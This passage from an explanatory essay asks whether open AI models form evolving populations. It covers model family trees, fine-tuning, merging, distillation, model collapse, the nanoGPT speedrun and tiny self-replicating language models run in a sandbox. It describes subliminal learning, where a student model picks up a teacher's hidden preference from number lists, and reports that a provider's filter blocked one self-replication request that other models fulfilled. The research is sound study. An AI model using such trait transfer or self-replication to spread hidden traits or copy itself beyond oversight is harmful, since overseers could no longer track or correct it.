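Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, but siblings were also more alike than parent and child. The opposite would be expected if each child copied its parent with random errors. Siblings can be more alike when they change in the same direction. For example, if a parent lists ten languages and two of its children list only English, the children match each other but differ from the parent. Many of the observed changes followed this pattern. Fine-tuned models listed fewer languages and shifted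 towards English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'. In about 15% of cases the child had a different licence from its parent, often a looser one, even where the parent's terms may have forbidden that.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. That may be right, but a trend from parent to child is not evidence of selection. If every fine-tuner replaced Google's licence with a standard one, looser licences would become more common even if all models left equal numbers of descendants. Metadata also doesn't determine how a model behaves. About 30% of derived models have pages with phrases such as "automatically generated", so siblings may look alike partly because the same software wrote their pages.

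The records have large gaps. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent. Similarities between weights can often reveal descent, however, even after fine-tuning or merging. Totals also depend on what researchers include. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports 3.02 million parent–child links in July 2025. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) kept only 682,785 links, although it started from a larger collection in February 2026.

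Wei and colleagues started with 2.56 million models, of which about 685,000 ended up in their network. These included 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges. Only 29,286 models, about 4% of the network, had both a parent and descendants, so most derived models have so far had no offspring.

### What passes from the old model to the new

Suppose the library wants a version of Gemma that writes catalogue entries in its house style. The technicians copy the weight file and fine-tune the copy on 5,000 good entries. The new model starts with all of its parent's weights, which training then adjusts. It has exactly one parent, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a tree of models by this single-parent relation.

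Many developers save memory by training an adapter instead. In LoRA, a common method, the original weights stay fixed and training produces two thin tables of numbers. The software multiplies these tables together and adds the result to the original weights. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a small adapter needs 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. Wei and colleagues counted 270,177 adapters, more than any other kind of derived model. An adapter does nothing without its base model, so copying the adapter alone copies only the difference between parent and child.

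If another library has fine-tuned Gemma to answer legal questions, the technicians can merge the two models. The simplest way is to average each weight with its counterpart, so 0.30 in one model and 0.40 in the other become 0.35. The merged model has two parents, and Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction. *modelDNA* describes a way to estimate each parent's share from samples of the weights.

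In distillation, the technicians have Gemma answer 50,000 questions and train a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model, or student, inherits none of Gemma's weights and can have a different design. It learns to behave like Gemma on similar questions, but may not learn skills that none of the questions required.

A developer who retrains a model from scratch begins with random weights, so only the training recipe carries over from the old model. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as descent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it takes another model's weights, which excludes models that share only a design or code. Dalla Riva, however, lists next-generation training among the ways models reproduce.

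| Method | What passes to the new model | Does the old model survive? | Can the new model be a parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All the weights, which training then alters | Yes, unless someone overwrites the only file | Yes, though an adapter also needs its base |
| Merging | A mixture of the parents' weights | Yes, all the parents do | Yes, if it is still compatible with a partner or someone fine-tunes it |
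| Distillation | Behaviour, by way of the teacher's outputs | Yes, because training the student leaves the teacher alone | Yes, including as a teacher |
| Retraining from scratch | The recipe | Yes | Yes, and others can reuse its recipe |

### One model or two

Dalla Riva treats gradient training, the repeated small adjustment of weights to reduce errors, as development when it happens within one training run. In his account, whole trained models and the lineages that connect them are what evolve. He counts fine-tuning, distillation and next-generation training as reproduction, and changes to the design or the data as mutations.

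Fine-tuning is hard to distinguish from the training that came before it because both consist of gradient training. Suppose a developer stops a run on Friday, saves a checkpoint and resumes on Monday. Nobody would say that this creates a new model. But if she had published the checkpoint over the weekend, Dalla Riva's account would seem to make the later model its offspring, even though its weights would be the same in both cases.

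One might therefore prefer to say that fine-tuning changes one continuing individual. A woman who goes to medical school gains new skills but remains the same person. The library's Gemma likewise keeps most of its earlier abilities and gains a house style. This description would seem plainly correct if the technicians had trained their only copy and saved the result over the old file.

Whether the original model survives doesn't settle whether the library's model is its offspring or a later stage of it. The unmodified Gemma is still on Hugging Face, whereas no caterpillar remains after it becomes a moth, which suggests that the library's model is an offspring. But a bacterium reproduces by dividing, and no parent remains afterwards. And if Google deleted the original Gemma next year, that would hardly turn the library's model from an offspring into a later stage.

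The technicians copied the file, which produced a second model, and then trained the copy, which changed it much as growth changes a caterpillar. These two steps usually happen together, but only the training is development. The family trees also record copying, which is why Granite could have 18 children while a caterpillar can become only one moth.

A model can be copied without branching into separate lineages. Suppose a company trains its assistant further every month, moves all its customers to the new version and stores the old file. The files accumulate, but only one lineage is active, so there are no competing variants to select among. This is better described as development, at least until somebody trains two different versions from one of the stored files. By the same reasoning, the further trained model that OpenAI gave its Navier–Stokes agents partway through their work was a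 later stage of the same individual, unless the company was also training rival versions from the same checkpoint.

### When derived models would form a Darwinian population

Even if derived models are offspring, they may not evolve by natural selection. Dalla Riva states four conditions under which, he argues, trained models form a Darwinian population:

- Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, design, training recipe or dataset.
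- Through inherited changes, lineages come to differ in which states of the world they can tell apart.
- The better a lineage is expected to perform in use, the more likely people are to copy it, keep it, fine-tune it, distil it or build on it.
- Performance in use means that of the whole model across the relevant tasks.

Fine-tuned and merged models easily meet the condition about structure, but that condition is too weak. An offspring model could inherit 30 billion weights and still lose the one skill that made its parent popular. Selection requires offspring to resemble their parents in the trait that affects success, and comparing licences and languages can't show whether they do. A better test would be whether fine-tuned descendants of high-scoring models score higher than those of low-scoring models after similar training.

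Models clearly vary, but the link between success and offspring is less certain. Wei and colleagues examined it indirectly by counting the new models developers built in the 90 days after each derived model appeared. They subtracted the number based on the parent alone from the number based on the derived model alone, then divided by the total, including any based on both. If three new models came from the derived model alone, two from the parent alone and one from both, the score would be 1/6, or about 0.17. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and the average was −0.53.

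Developers therefore mostly started again from the parent, even though many of the derived models were presumably better at the tasks they had been trained for. This doesn't refute Dalla Riva, because a general model may be a better base than a specialised one. But it suggests that how many descendants a model has depends on how easily others can build on it, which can differ from how well it serves users.

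The requirement about whole models holds when a library chooses between two assistants, but less well when a developer merges two models and discards their conflicting changes, because the developer is choosing among parts.

Dalla Riva does not claim that today's commercial models meet all the assumptions of his theory. To predict how a population would change, he also assumes that a model's fitness does not depend on which other models are present and that the tasks stay roughly the same for a while. He finds these two assumptions more plausible for populations of tiny laboratory models. In his own experiments with such models, the inherited trait was a setting in the training recipe.

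### What if reproduction requires shared matter?

No digital copy meets Griesemer's requirement of material overlap, so if we keep the requirement, none of the four methods is reproduction. The trees on Hugging Face would then be records of copying and revision, like a list of a textbook's successive editions, and fine-tuning would be something people do to a copy.

If we drop the requirement, as the case of retroviruses suggests we should when studying selection, all four methods become candidates, but so does almost any influence of one model on another. For example, a rival company's model whose training data included a few pages of Gemma's text would count as Gemma's offspring to some small degree.

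Griesemer thinks material overlap between parent and offspring matters because working parts bring with them the ability to use them. By this reasoning, fine-tuning and merging have something that functions like overlap, while distillation and retraining do not. A fine-tuned model starts as a complete working network that could answer questions before its new training began. A distilled student receives only examples and needs a network of its own to learn from them.

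Selection can operate in either group if the new models meet Lewontin's conditions. But distillation transmits a sample of the parent's behavior, so some behaviors may not be passed on.

### Model collapse as drift

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats a model's knowledge as a list of items, each with some probability of appearing in the model's output. To produce the next generation, he draws samples from the parent and sets each item's probability in the child to its frequency in those samples. This is the Wright–Fisher process, which biologists use to model drift, the spread or loss of gene variants by chance in a population of limited size.

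Suppose an item makes up 1% of a parent's output, and a child learns from 200 samples. On average the item appears twice, but there is a 13% chance that it doesn't appear at all, in which case neither the child nor its descendants ever produce it. Gilestro measures diversity as the probability that two samples are different items. With n samples per generation, drift multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/n on average each generation, so with 200 samples about 61% of the original remains after 100 generations.

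Models that learn from earlier models' output deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse. Several had already compared it to drift when Gilestro demonstrated it with a network that draws handwritten digits. The original training images included 30 kinds, ten digits in three thicknesses. He trained each new copy of the network only on the previous copy's drawings, and within 15 generations the 30 kinds had become one blurred shape. When he made about 10% of each generation's training images real, all 30 kinds survived.

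Trained networks don't copy frequencies exactly, and their errors can speed up collapse or slow it down. The image network favoured common kinds and collapsed faster than it would have through drift alone. Networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data, so they collapsed more slowly but also produced false items.

Fresh real data act like immigrants who bring lost gene variants back into a population. In Gilestro's model, the diversity preserved depends on the number of real samples, not their share of the training data. If m real samples join each generation and form a small minority, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation therefore preserves two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve 95%. Preserving a particular rare item takes far more real data. If something occurs once in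 10,000 real examples, adding 10,000 of them each generation gives only a 63% chance of including it in any one generation.

In model collapse, the population consists of the samples each child model learns from, not of models. Each generation has one parent model and one child model, so there is no selection between models. Model collapse is therefore drift among items of knowledge within a single line of models.

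### Averaged parents and merged parents

A child model can also learn from the averaged outputs of several parent models. Gilestro compares this to blending inheritance, the idea that offspring are averages of their parents. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that, under blending inheritance, crossing would halve the effect of a rare useful variant in every generation until almost none was left. Mendel's discovery that organisms inherit discrete units answered this objection.

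Suppose one of four models gives a certain rare answer once in 1,000 outputs and the other three never give it. In their averaged output, the answer appears once in 4,000. If a child model is trained on 100 averaged samples, there is a 2.5% chance that the answer is among them. If the child is instead trained on 100 samples from one of the four models, chosen at random, there is a one in four chance that the chosen model is the one that gives the answer, and then a 9.5% chance that the answer is among its samples, or 2.4% overall. Using four parents instead of one therefore barely raises the chance that an answer this rare reaches the child.

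Merging weights can work better. Sex can combine useful mutations from different individuals in one descendant, which asexual reproduction can't do. Biologists call this advantage the Fisher–Muller effect. Gilestro looked for it by training three adapters on the same base model, for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and then merging them. With a base of 0.5 billion weights, the merged model scored 65% overall and the best specialist 59%. With 7 billion weights, the scores were 87% and 81%. Only the merged models were competent at all three kinds of task.

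That advantage disappeared on harder tasks. The averaged 7-billion-weight model scored 41%, the same as the best specialist, because averaging had diluted each specialist's skill. Sending each question to the specialist trained for it raised the score to 50%, but this leaves the three specialists unchanged and produces no offspring.

Repeated merging lowered accuracy in another experiment, in which three lineages learned a new skill in each of six generations. Lineages that never merged ended with about 80% accuracy, while those that had to merge with a contemporary every generation ended with 27%. Lineages that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier ended with 66%.

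Gilestro also added selection by replacing the worst lineage after each generation with a new one started from the best. Average scores rose faster at first but finished at about the same level. Selection could make little difference because every lineage was going to learn all six skills anyway. A fairer test would let lineages discover skills that the others might never acquire.

Biologists often treat two populations as separate species when they can no longer produce healthy, fertile offspring together. Gilestro found a similar barrier when merging models that had learned conflicting conventions. He taught two language models to sort lists in opposite directions when the question did not specify one. On these questions, each parent scored about 24%, while the merged model scored between 2% and 16% in three runs. In small image classifiers, the merged model's accuracy fell from 97% to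 3% as more classes had conflicting labels.

Long separation alone did no such damage. Gilestro trained pairs of classifiers on different classes for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training. Each scored about 50% because it had forgotten the other's classes, but averaging the two produced a model that scored 95.5%. In a separate test with 39 pairs of language models, how often the parents gave different answers moderately predicted how badly a merge would go, but the distance between their weights did not predict it.

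From this Gilestro concludes that the unit of inheritance in a population of models is a convention, a way of answering a class of questions, more than a set of weights or facts. Conventions explain why some of his merges failed, but the case for them as units of *selection* is weaker, because he did not test whether models with one convention leave more descendants than models with another. He also had to teach the conflicts deliberately, and lineages that only specialised never lost the ability to merge.

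### A preference hidden in numbers

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and fine-tuned a student on only the numbers it produced. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) quotes one reply as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student trained on an owl-loving teacher's numbers will also mention owls in answers to everyday questions.

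In the original experiments, the student and the teacher came from the same base model, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different random starting weights. Their explanation is that the teacher's weights are only a short distance from the base model's. If a student starts from that base, training it to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, which can also give it the teacher's love of owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that the link between an animal and certain numbers is essentially arbitrary, so a student with a different internal structure would not link them in the same way.

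In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the base the two models have to share. They used Pythia, a family of small models that includes versions with different starting weights or a different order of training data. They counted a run as a clear success if the student favoured the animal more than every control student did.

| What teacher and student shared | Clear successes | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
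|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The numbers in every row were well above chance. A shared base is therefore not necessary, though it makes the effect much stronger. Preferences even passed between Pythia and OLMo, a model family with a different design, in 14% of runs.

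Part of the signal is how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% remained in OLMo.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and it depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt matched the one from its training, but in only 13% when there was no prompt, against a normal rate of 9%. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model, so adapters can't be the whole explanation. Neither result shows how often unintended traits spread in ordinary commercial distillation.

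A student in these experiments has two kinds of parent, since it inherits its weights from the base model and a preference from the teacher. Griesemer's point about blueprints applies here, because the numbers have much less effect on a student that lacks the teacher's internal structure, and close relatives are the most likely to share that structure. The trees on Hugging Face may not show what a model inherited from a teacher. If the library trained its catalogue model on text from another library's legal model, the tree would show both as children of Gemma, but not that the catalogue model had acquired a trait from the legal model.

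## Training recipes and datasets as the inherited part

When developers retrain a model from scratch, they keep only the training recipe, often with changes. A public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun has recorded a line of such recipes since 2024.

### A line of training scripts

Contestants in the speedrun try to train a small language model with 124 million weights as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text called FineWeb. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and 3.28 means it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, traces the contest's script to one in the llm.c project, which descends from an older program, NanoGPT. Each record-holder publishes a faster script, and the next contestant edits it.

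| Record | Main change | Time in minutes | Minutes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting script from llm.c | 45 | – |
| 2 | Better-tuned learning rate and a new way to represent word order | 31.4 | 13.6 |
| 3 | A new optimizer, Muon, to calculate the changes to the weights | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| 4 | Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | Several changes to the network's design and starting values | 15.2 | 7.1 |
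| 6 | Muon's extra work shared among the chips | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 7 | A newer version of PyTorch, the software library the script uses | 12.0 | 1.1 |

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), according to a count by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). Four of those records credit an AI agent alongside a person. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) announced that an automated system had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

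Agents have done more of the editing in another version of the contest, which counts training steps, each a single update to the weights, instead of minutes. Contestants may change only the optimizer and a few related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Claude Code's best script needed 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the human baseline. In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compared 18 AI models, each starting from a script that needed 3,290 steps. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 without internet access, while the human record had reached 2,600.

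### The recipe as genotype

A moth's offspring inherit its genes and build new bodies from them. In the speedrun, each contestant inherits a script and uses it to train new weights. The script looks like the genotype, training like development, and the weights like the phenotype. The training run is judged by its speed and final loss. After that, nobody needs the weights, and the next contestant starts from the script. In Hull's terms, the script is the replicator and the training run is the interactor.

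If the script is a genotype, it should produce much the same model each time. To check a claimed record, Prime Intellect trains the same recipe eight times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance details such as the starting weights. It accepts the recipe only if the average loss of the eight runs is below 3.27859, a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. This implies that a single run's loss typically differs from the average by about 0.0013, or 0.04%.

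Some of the agents found that the loss also changes when they rerun a recipe with the same seed, though by less, because the chips don't give exactly the same results every time. Biologists call this kind of variation developmental noise. Identical twins, for example, have different fingerprints.

Two models with almost the same loss can differ internally. In the Pythia experiments by Tang and colleagues, hidden preferences passed far less often between models that shared only a recipe and a data order than between models that shared a base. A recipe thus reproduces a model's overall ability far more reliably than its internal details. Reproducing overall ability is enough for selection in the speedrun, where only speed and loss count.

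Changes to the script carry over to later versions, which often modify them further. Record 14 added tables of numbers called value embeddings to the network. The next three records rearranged these tables, split them and thinned them out. The four records, which also included other changes, cut the time from 4.66 to 3.57 minutes.

Contestants also inherit parts that do nothing. In early 2026, an agent called Station found that the software had been ignoring one of the script's settings, which people had missed for months. While the software ignored it, that setting was a passive replicator, like DNA that no cell reads. Other inherited parts become harmful as the rest of the script changes. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code remove such parts from its best script and retune some settings, the script needed about 20 fewer steps.

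Changes to the weights, by contrast, are lost, because each contestant starts training again from new random weights. If a lucky seed produces an unusually good model, the next contestant gets no benefit. A contestant could try to pass on the luck by writing the seed into the script, but the seed would probably stop being lucky once somebody changed the network. The rules discourage this by requiring enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target. Prime Intellect goes further and uses seeds that the agents can't change.

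### Old weights and borrowed ideas

Comparing weights to a phenotype works less well when a new model starts from old weights. Suppose the library wants to improve its fine-tuned catalogue model after a year. If the technicians train that model further, the new one inherits both its weights and its recipe. If they instead run last year's script on a newly released Gemma, the new model inherits its weights from Google and its fine-tuning recipe from the library's old model. In both cases the weights are part of what the new model inherits, so they are not just phenotype.

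People also read recipes and redesign them, whereas a cell copies DNA without checking its effects. A contestant who sees training become unstable can discard the weights and edit the script to prevent the problem in later runs. What happens to the weights can therefore change the inherited recipe more readily than what happens to a moth's body can change the DNA in its germ line.

Such foresight reduces how much selection explains, but people can't predict very well which changes will help. The Decoder reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR (2026) estimates that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 in labour, but calls this figure very rough. The published line contains only the successes, so most of the selection takes place among attempts that never become records, and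 the line itself has few competing branches.

Deliberate design can also find combinations that a population would miss if it could try only one mutation at a time and discarded every harmful one. When Claude Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

Parts of recipes also move easily between laboratories. METR sorted the speedrun records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the speedrun made it 1.6 times faster. Multiplied together, these factors give roughly the whole 31-fold speedup.

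For example, speedrun contestants took a limit on the network's output values from Google's Gemma 2 and later tightened it, saving about 10 seconds. Muon, which came partly from a similar contest for image classifiers, spread from the speedrun to the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who wrote NanoGPT, as saying that many recent improvements to his separate nanochat project also came from the speedrun.

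Bacteria have mixed ancestry too, but an idea that moves without any code is harder to match in biology. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gives agents the previous record's script and asks them to reproduce the next improvement, in some cases with a description of it. The description can be as loose as a passage from a research paper. An agent that succeeds with such a description has inherited the improvement, but it may not have copied any of the code that first implemented it. Hull's replicator doesn't fit this case because it passes on its structure directly. Lewontin's conditions still could, because for heredity they require only that later recipes resemble the ones they came from.

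But such resemblance is weak evidence of descent. In Prime Intellect's August trial, almost every model found the same winning ideas, although none could look up the others' work. They had probably been trained on much of the same published research. Two similar recipes may therefore both derive from the literature, with neither descended from the other.

### What datasets carry

The speedrun's rules forbid changes to the stream of training text. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, one contestant trained a model in 2.77 minutes by dividing the text into tokens differently, but the result didn't count. Every script in the official line uses the same data, so selection can't act on differences in data.

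Developers routinely reuse old datasets, filter out text they consider poor and add text written by earlier models. A dataset can be copied exactly and edited into new versions, so it has its own line of descent, which may cross those of many models.

Suppose the library's old catalogue model writes "circa" in full where human cataloguers write "c.", and the technicians add its entries to a dataset. Entries with "circa" now make up 2% of the dataset. A filter keeps 60% of them and 30% of the others, perhaps because it favours longer entries, and the share with "circa" rises to 3.9%. If a new model trained on these entries uses "circa" just as often, and its output goes through the same filter, the share in the next dataset is 7.5%.

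The new model can acquire the habit without any of the old model's weights or code, and it might have a different design and come from another company. The process resembles distillation, except that nobody has to choose a teacher model. The filter favours "circa" whichever model wrote it, so the habit can spread even if neither model is popular. Selection here acts on a feature of the text, but it would act on whole datasets if developers kept the ones that trained successful models and abandoned the rest.

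Dalla Riva describes a wider version of this feedback. Models also write code that becomes part of the infrastructure people use, so they help create the world that later models learn about. He relates this to niche construction, the biologists' term for how organisms alter their own and their descendants' surroundings, as beavers do by building dams.

Data can pass on traits within one line of models only if later models in that line have more access to it than other models do. If every company's new models learn equally from text that Gemma wrote, that text won't make Gemma's successors more like Gemma than other companies' new models are, just as a beaver's dam changes the stream for other animals as well as beavers. A company's private transcripts can pass on traits within its own line because normally only its own later models learn from them.

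### Where inheritance stops

If a dataset can be inherited, it is hard to say why the chips and the engineers are not. Like datasets, they recur each time a laboratory trains a model, and the model could not exist without them. In the 1990s, biologists and philosophers had a similar dispute over whether organisms inherit nests, burrows and sunlight.

In 1994, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray defended developmental systems theory, which, as Griesemer explains, tries to account for the stability of form across generations without appealing to a genetic blueprint. They replaced the gene with the whole developmental system, meaning all the resources that recur in each generation and help rebuild the life cycle. For a plant, these include sunlight as well as genes. Griffiths and Gray counted only resources that contribute to features with an evolutionary explanation, such as a person's thumbs but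 not a scar.

Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison replied to the theory in 1996 with the extended replicator. They agreed that organisms inherit more than genes, but they counted as replicators only resources that exist because of what they do in development. Bacteria that an insect passes to its young can qualify if insects evolved to pass them on because the bacteria help the young grow. Sunlight also helps organisms grow, but it doesn't qualify because the sun would shine even if nothing grew.

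The table applies the two criteria to a laboratory.

| Resource | Developmental systems theory | Extended replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Inherited, because it recurs and shapes each model | Inherited where people keep it because it trained good models |
| Data | Inherited, even if it is unfiltered web text | Inherited if people chose and kept it for its effect on training; web text as such is not, because people wrote it for other reasons |
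| Hardware | Inherited, because every training run needs it | Individual chips are not, because earlier chips don't serve as their templates; chip designs may be |
| Staff | Inherited, if their skills recur and shape the models | The people are not, but methods they teach to newcomers may be |

The speedrun gives some support to the wider criterion. Record 7 saved 1.1 minutes just because Jordan upgraded PyTorch, so the script alone doesn't determine training time. Contestants have also fitted their scripts closely to the H100 chip. Someone who copies only the script and runs it on older software or other chips may not get the same speed.

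However, the wider criterion is too broad for predicting selection. Every official contestant uses the same kind of chip, so the chips are necessary but can't explain why one script beats another. The extended replicator leaves out sunlight and individual chips, but it can still include things that all competitors share. PyTorch qualifies because its developers copy and improve it partly for its effect on training, yet an upgrade that everyone adopts doesn't favour any lineage. Selection also requires that differences in the resource follow lines of descent. Hardware would meet this condition if one company trained each of its new models on special chips that its competitors could not buy.

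By the wider criterion, a model inherits the whole laboratory, including its buildings and electricity supply. That may help explain why one company's successive models resemble each other, but a laboratory does not reproduce just by training another model. It comes closer when some of its researchers leave to found a new company. They can take their methods and habits, though normally not the code, the data or the chips. If the new laboratory's models resemble the old one's, much of the inheritance will have come through the staff, who carried the recipe mostly as knowledge and had to write the code again.

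## Small language models made to reproduce in a sandbox

In the nanoGPT speedrun, people decide which training script to keep and how to change it. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, removed people from that cycle. He made tiny language models that write the program for training their own successors, and let them reproduce in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer. In later experiments, the offspring inherited a weight file instead of this training recipe, or were distilled from their parent by learning from text it wrote. The three kinds of inheritance produced very different results.

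### A description used twice

A language model can't ordinarily read its own weights, so it can't copy itself by inspection. Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, showed that a machine can in principle build another as complicated as itself, even though a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. Xie's self-copying agents follow his design.

Von Neumann's machine has three working parts and a description on a tape. A constructor builds whatever a description specifies. A copier duplicates a description without acting on it. A controller starts the copier, then the constructor, and finally attaches the copied description to the new machine. If the tape describes all three parts, the machine produces a second complete machine with its own tape, which none of the parts could do alone.

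Suppose builders follow written instructions to put up a print shop, then photocopy the instructions and leave the copy inside. Because the pages are photocopied, the instructions don't need to include their own text, which would lead to an endless series of copies within copies. Cells use DNA in much the same way, as a guide for making proteins and as something to copy. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024) note in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* that von Neumann described this dual use before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

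Von Neumann also considered random errors in the description. An error in the part that describes the constructor, copier or controller makes the next generation sterile, but offspring with an error in the description of some additional part can still reproduce and pass the change on. He concluded that a random mutation would most probably be lethal, but could be harmless and inheritable.

### Three generations of copies

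In Hintze's experiments, the description is a 1,791-character text that is also a working program. A control program, which he calls the box, runs it. The program creates a small network with 1.2 million weights and trains it on the program's own text until the network has almost memorised it. The box then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!", and the model writes out what it has learned, one character at a time. The box runs the result as the next generation's program.

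The text is therefore both the program that trains the new model and the data that the model learns to write. In Hull's terms, the text is the replicator and the trained model is the interactor.

The sandbox picks each character according to the probabilities the model gives, so it occasionally picks a wrong one, which is a mutation. Hintze followed one line for three generations and collected 20 offspring texts from each model. The numbers of exact copies were 14, 15 and 14, or about one mutation in every 5,400 characters. None of the altered texts could reproduce. One saved its new model under a garbled name, so the sandbox couldn't find it.

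To see whether offspring would inherit a harmless change, he added 1,027 characters of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. One offspring had "evs." where its parent had "ever". All 20 of that offspring's children had the same error, and so did all 20 children of one of them.

Claude Opus 5.5, working as a coding assistant, wrote the original text. Hintze then described the box to other models and asked them to write their own. Five of nine leading models produced a text that worked for at least two generations, as did two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. None of the 18 models he ran locally, rounded to 4 bits, succeeded. When he sent the same request directly to Opus 5.5, the provider's content filter blocked the request.

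### Selection for better copying

Almost every change was fatal, which left selection few variants to act on, so Hintze wrote a second ancestor text that stores the training settings in 48 extra lines. Each setting is the sum of several lines, and the program skips any line it can't read, so a copying error usually raises or lowers a setting slightly without breaking anything. He deliberately made this ancestor copy itself inaccurately, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

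He then let 100 models compete. Each could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations, which had to cover its own training and one trillion for each offspring. Training the ancestor took 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring, about one of them an exact copy. The sandbox pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 models at random. It did not score performance, so a model could gain only by leaving more offspring that worked.

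Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. The population nearly died out in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. In the last generation, 88 models could reproduce, and all of them had inherited the same two mutations. The first made the network slightly wider, and the model in which it arose copied itself exactly in 12 of 21 attempts. The second arose one generation later and mainly made training adjust the weights in larger steps, which raised the figure to 21 of 25.

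An earlier population went extinct in generation 18 because Hintze chose its parents only by how few resources they used to replicate. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places, but its offspring couldn't reproduce.

### A task solved while other parts drifted

Hintze also gave one line of models a task other than copying, a simple game in which an agent six squares wide has to catch falling blocks two squares wide and avoid those four squares wide. The agent's four sensors have a gap in the middle, so it can't tell the two sizes apart from a single reading and has to remember earlier ones. A string of 64 letters in the text controls the agent's moves.

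A model that has memorised its text would hardly ever vary the controlling letters, so the training program used several versions of the text, with about 1 in 16 of those letters changed at random. The model learned to vary about four of the controlling letters in each offspring while writing the rest of the text accurately.

At each step, the sandbox collected 20 offspring texts, scored their letters on 80 trials and continued from the best one that could reproduce. The score rose from 47.5% to 80% within 8 steps, which is higher than any agent without memory can score. It reached 100% at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one GPU. A program that changed the letters at random and kept the best result improved about as fast, so the language model was not much better than random alteration at finding good changes.

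Parts of the text that didn't affect the score changed in no particular direction. At step 2, a mutation roughly doubled the resources needed to make a copy, which didn't lower the model's score. At step 97, another mutation left the program unable to write three of the twelve letters it was supposed to vary.

Two other lines carried material with no function. One had 100 facts written as questions and answers. After 300 steps, 26 had changed, and one now read "Sporo played at Wimbledon?" The other carried a short story by Ambrose Bierce, which lost its title and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Hintze counts this as drift too. But selection in that line favoured copying that used fewer resources, so the deletions may have survived because they made copying more efficient.

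### Weights inherited, text expressed

In the reverse arrangement, only the first generation is trained. Each model has 10,761 weights and again writes a text, but this text is a program that copies the model's weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as the offspring. The offspring inherits these weights and writes its own text. An error in the parent's text can affect how the program builds the offspring, but the offspring doesn't inherit the error. The weights are now the genotype, and the text is part of the phenotype.

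Hintze used the block game again and gave better players more offspring. He ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor got 50% of the trials right.

| Chance that a given weight changes | Average number of weights changed per offspring | Average accuracy at the end | Highest accuracy of any population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 57% | 65% |
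| 3 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 59% | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 60% | 77% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 57% | 68% |

Improvement stalled at every mutation rate, and many populations died out. At the highest rate, 75 of the 100 did, because harmful mutations built up faster than selection removed them. The copying program takes up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 characters, so most mutations that changed the text damaged the program. In the line that solved the game, by contrast, most of the variation was in the letters that controlled the agent.

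Another 12 populations at the highest rate survived by ceasing to mutate. In each population, independently of the others, the models began writing the same two extra characters in the line that alters the weights. The computer then treated the rest of the line as a comment and ignored it, so the program copied the weights exactly.

### Why selection favours exact copying

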